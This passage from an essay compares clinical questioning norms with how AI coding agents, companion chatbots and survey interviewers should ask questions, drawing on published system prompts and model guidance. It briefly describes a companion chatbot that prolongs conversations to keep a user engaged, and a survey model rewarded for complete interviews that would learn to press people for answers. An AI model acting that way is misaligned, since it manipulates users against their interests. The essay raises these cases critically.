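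Anthropic also publishes its system prompts, the instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. In the prompt for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic asks the model to avoid asking more than one question per reply and to address even an ambiguous query before asking for clarification. Both rules remained in April 2026, according to *Claude Opus 4.7 — System Prompt Diff*, an unofficial comparison of versions.

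A limit of one question is consistent with the clinical advice against compound questions. Answering before asking is the opposite of what doctors learn. It suits the question about Rochester much better than one about a sore leg that might be a blood clot. It can fail even when nothing is at stake, because people may overlook a question that comes with a long answer, as they did in one of Google's small studies.

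### The norms in three other jobs

The examples below are a coding agent with a vague task, a companion chatbot whose user has had a bad week, and an interviewer running a survey.

| Norm | Coding agent | Companion | Survey interviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start open | Reverses for design choices, holds for bugs | Holds | Weakens, because the script sets the order |
| Avoid leading | Weakens for choices, holds for facts | Holds | Holds, but consistency comes first |
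| Ask permission | Applies to actions more than subjects | Holds, including for remembered details | Becomes stricter |
| Ask with a purpose | Holds | Needs a different test | Holds, but the purpose is the researcher's |

### A coding agent with a vague task

*The model will hand you a confident plan for anything* (Leth, 2026) describes planning a feature that would let users create their own categories. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, proposed storing the categories in the app's settings. Leth asked what would happen if someone had two devices. The settings didn't sync between devices, so the categories had to move into the app's main data.

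An agent that opened like a doctor might ask, "What would you like the categories to do?" The developer would probably reply, "Just let people add them," because nothing in the question suggests that there is a decision to make. A better question offers options:

"Should someone's categories appear on all their devices, or only on the one where they created them? Syncing takes longer to build, but I recommend it because people will expect to find their categories on a new phone."

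Narrow options are a fault in a clinic because a patient's pain may be neither sharp nor dull. Here the developer is deciding what to build, so the options can't misdescribe an existing fact, although the agent may still leave out a good one. The recommendation also steers the developer toward an answer, which would be wrong when asking about a symptom, but a developer choosing between designs may well want advice. People tend to accept what an assistant proposes, so the agent should explain the reason for its recommendation and the drawback.

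Bugs are different because something has already happened and the developer saw part of it. If the app keeps crashing, the agent should ask, "What were you doing when it crashed?" A question like "It started after the last update, didn't it?" could lead the agent to spend an hour in the wrong part of the code. Debugging is very close to taking a history, and an agent may have to switch between the two ways of asking several times in one session.

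In the experiments on cooking and planning tasks, asking more questions didn't reliably uncover what mattered, which supports the norm about purpose. A coding agent has even less reason to ask needless questions, because it can often find the answer by reading the code. *evolution of claude system prompts*, a comparison of Anthropic's prompts, lists using tools first to resolve ambiguity among the most reliable patterns.

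An agent that never asks questions has to make assumptions, and the risk of a mistake grows with each one. Suppose a programming task involves ten independent details, and the agent guesses each one correctly 95% of the time. The chance that it gets all ten right is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. With twenty details, the chance falls to 36%, so the finished program will probably contain a mistake even though each guess seemed too safe to be worth a question.

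A second essay by the same developer, *The model won't question your premise* (Leth, 2026), shows how such a mistake can stay hidden. Leth was building a food diary app that tries to work out which food is making someone ill, and tested it on invented diaries in which one food was the culprit. The model had made that food cause symptoms about half the time, a figure nobody had chosen. Most people would notice such a severe reaction without an app. Leth adjusted the app over several rounds of tests before trying a milder reaction, and then the earlier results no longer held.

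This is one developer's experience, so it doesn't show how often such things happen, but it illustrates why telling a model to ask when it is uncertain may not be enough. The model may not treat a default as a decision. A more dependable rule would be to list the assumptions before starting. In OpenAI's example of a business trip to London, the model lists the dates, non-stop flights, three hotel nights and a $4,000 budget limit, then asks for corrections before booking. A user can check ten assumptions much more quickly than they can answer ten questions.

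When an agent carries out tasks for a user, it mostly needs permission for actions. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the model to delete old promotional emails and unsubscribe from newsletters. The model offers to archive the emails instead, and to show a list of the newsletters before unsubscribing. OpenAI also warned that asking people to confirm trivial actions could train them to approve everything. A doctor's request for consent can become a formality in the same way.

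### A companion hearing about a bad week

The clinical practice of starting with an open question suits companion chatbots with little change. If someone writes, "I've had an awful week," the chatbot can let them choose the subject by asking "What happened?" rather than "Was it work again?" Unlike a doctor, the chatbot may never need to narrow down to closed questions, because it has no diagnosis to reach.

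Suppose a person tells a companion chatbot that their sister forgot their birthday. The companion could ask, "How did you feel about that?" It shouldn't ask, "How long has she been treating you like this?", because that assumes the forgotten birthday is part of a pattern of bad treatment. A doctor can check a doubtful symptom with an examination, but the companion will never hear from the sister. In August 2026, OpenAI clarified how its models should handle false or unsupported premises (*Model Release Notes*, 2026). A companion also needs to avoid introducing such premises in its own questions.

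The test for purpose doesn't transfer well to companions. A doctor's question is usually worth asking only if the answer could change what happens next, but a companion often isn't going to do anything next. Applied strictly, the test would rule out nearly every question a sympathetic listener asks. If helping people feel heard also counts as a purpose, almost any question passes. A more useful test is whom the question benefits.

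Suppose a person tells a companion chatbot, "Thanks, I'm going to bed." The chatbot could answer, "Sleep well," or it could ask, "Before you go, what do you wish she had said?" A doctor asks about other concerns to deal with them while the patient is there. The chatbot's question is open, kind and relevant, but its main effect at bedtime is to keep the person awake and talking.

Developers have begun to write rules against this. The April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7 includes an instruction not to ask for another turn when someone is ready to stop. OpenAI reduced teaser-style endings in one of its models in March 2026, and since October 2025 its Spec has discouraged language that could make people isolated or emotionally reliant on the assistant. A companion app might therefore ask, "Is there someone you'd like to tell about this?" The question invites a yes, but it directs the user towards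 someone outside the app, and the user can easily say no.

Asking permission matters less for the birthday, which the person brought up, than for things the companion remembers. Asking whether this reminds them of their father's drinking raises a sensitive subject that they mentioned once, perhaps months ago. Mowshowitz describes new OpenAI guidance that favours working past context in silently or naturally. That is considerate when the detail is a preference for short answers, but the companion should let the person bring up their father's drinking, or say that it remembers and ask whether they want to talk about it.

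The companion could also ask, "Would you like some ideas about what to say to her, or would you rather just talk?" Although this is a closed question, it is one of the most useful to ask, because the companion gets permission before giving advice. If the person hints at suicide, the companion should ask about it directly, as a doctor would.

### An AI interviewer running a survey

A doctor adapts each question to the patient. A survey interviewer who does the same can ruin the results, because the researchers need to compare one person's answer with another's.

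The American trial of "anything else" and "something else" shows how much inconsistent wording could distort a survey. Suppose an AI interviewer asked nurses about "anything else" and teachers about "something else". If they reacted as the patients did, it could report a difference of 37 percentage points between two groups that were exactly alike. If it asked everyone about "anything else", both figures might be too low, but the comparison would still hold, provided that both groups reacted to the wording in the same way. Asking everyone the same slightly leading question can therefore harm a survey less than asking each person a different, carefully neutral one.

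Suppose an agent conducting a survey asks, "How satisfied or dissatisfied are you with your local buses?" and someone replies, "The 42's fine, but the last one home often doesn't turn up." The agent might show sympathy, as a good clinician would, by saying, "That must be stressful. So you're dissatisfied?", but this suggests the answer. It should instead repeat the possible answers and let the person choose one. It can then ask, as it would ask every respondent, "What makes you say that?"

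People can interpret the same question differently. A respondent asked about local buses may want to know whether the airport coach counts. Under the strictest method, the interviewer replies that "local bus" means whatever the respondent thinks it means. Other survey researchers would let the interviewer explain the term, because identical wording is of little use if people end up answering different questions. A language model makes a compromise practical, in which the researchers write one explanation for each term and the agent gives it to anyone who seems confused.

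The program should also insert the main questions word for word, since a model asked to recite them may paraphrase. The model can write the follow-ups, which the researchers analyse separately. This division suits an agent like SparkMe, which was good at following up but asked rather wordy and slanted questions. Each main question should come before any follow-ups on its subject, so that slanted follow-ups can't affect the answer. They still make the respondent's explanations less reliable.

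Outside medicine, an interview doesn't have to start with an open question. A long interview about someone's working life can begin with a broad invitation to talk, as a doctor's would. A ten-minute survey often begins with an easy question, and the order has to be the same for everyone because early questions can affect later answers. Surveys also sometimes ask about the same thing twice to check that answers are consistent, which would be penalised as repetition under the four-norm rubric.

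Permission matters more in a survey than in a clinic because the respondent gets little in return. The interviewer should say how long the survey takes, what sensitive subjects it covers, who will keep the answers, and that the person can skip any question. Researchers have a reason to press for missing answers, since people who skip a question about income may differ from those who answer it. A model rewarded for complete interviews would learn to press too. The right to skip should therefore be part of the fixed script, and researchers should leave out sensitive questions they don't plan to analyse.

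### The librarian as another model

Librarians have their own method for working out what someone wants, the reference interview. When a reader asks, "Do you have any books on Egypt?", the librarian asks, "What would you like to know about Egypt?" rather than just pointing to the shelf. The reader explains that they are moving to Cairo and want to know how to bring a dog. Afterwards the librarian checks, "Does that answer your question?"

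A reader's conversation with a librarian is much closer to what most people want from a chatbot than a medical visit is. The reader decides what the conversation is for, and the librarian doesn't look for problems the reader hasn't mentioned. Librarians also help with almost any subject. They try to find out what a reader needs without demanding to know why. Someone looking for a book on divorce, for example, may not want to discuss their marriage. An agent modelled on a librarian would ask fewer questions than a doctor, and most would be about the request itself.

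Consultants are another useful model for agents that carry out long tasks. OpenAI has compared an agent's agreement with its user to a consulting firm's scope of work, which sets out in advance what the firm will do, how much it can spend and when it must come back for approval. Doctors and librarians do not work quite like this. Survey method applies more narrowly, but it is the best of these models whenever someone will compare the answers.

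### The case for keeping the clinical model

Each of these alternatives works well because it leaves something out. The librarian doesn't look for hidden dangers, the consultant has no particular method for discussing painful subjects, and the survey interviewer can't depart from the script to help. Medicine combines open listening, high stakes and consent. Within fifteen minutes, a family doctor may hear about a sore leg, check for a blood clot, learn that the patient's husband has left, and ask permission to talk about drinking.

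A general agent needs a range of questioning norms because it doesn't know in advance what kind of conversation it is in. A request for stretches for a sore leg looks like something to ask a librarian. A good librarian would find the stretches, but a doctor would ask about swelling first.

Askell and colleagues prefer to compare the agent to a brilliant friend who has the knowledge of a doctor, a lawyer or a financial adviser and speaks frankly. The model is attractive. Such a friend wouldn't conduct a formal interview, because a friend of twenty years already knows that you take blood thinners and that your sister always forgets your birthday. An agent may start a new conversation knowing none of this, and can take a history to learn enough to give advice like a friend's.

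A doctor's duties justify a doctor's manner. An agent that borrows the manner without the duties may lead people to answer as honestly as patients do, even though no professional rules protect them. In the experiment on extracting personal information, the sympathetic chatbot earned about as much trust as the harmless one. The question about swelling is still useful, but this risk is a reason to be strict about permission and about what happens to the answers.

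A general agent can reasonably ask questions like a librarian by default, and switch to clinical habits when an answer could reveal a serious danger or when the subject is something people tend to hide. Before taking an action it can't undo, it should confirm its assumptions as a consultant would. Noticing when to switch is difficult because the user may already have a harmless explanation for a warning sign, as the person with the sore leg did in calling it a pulled muscle.
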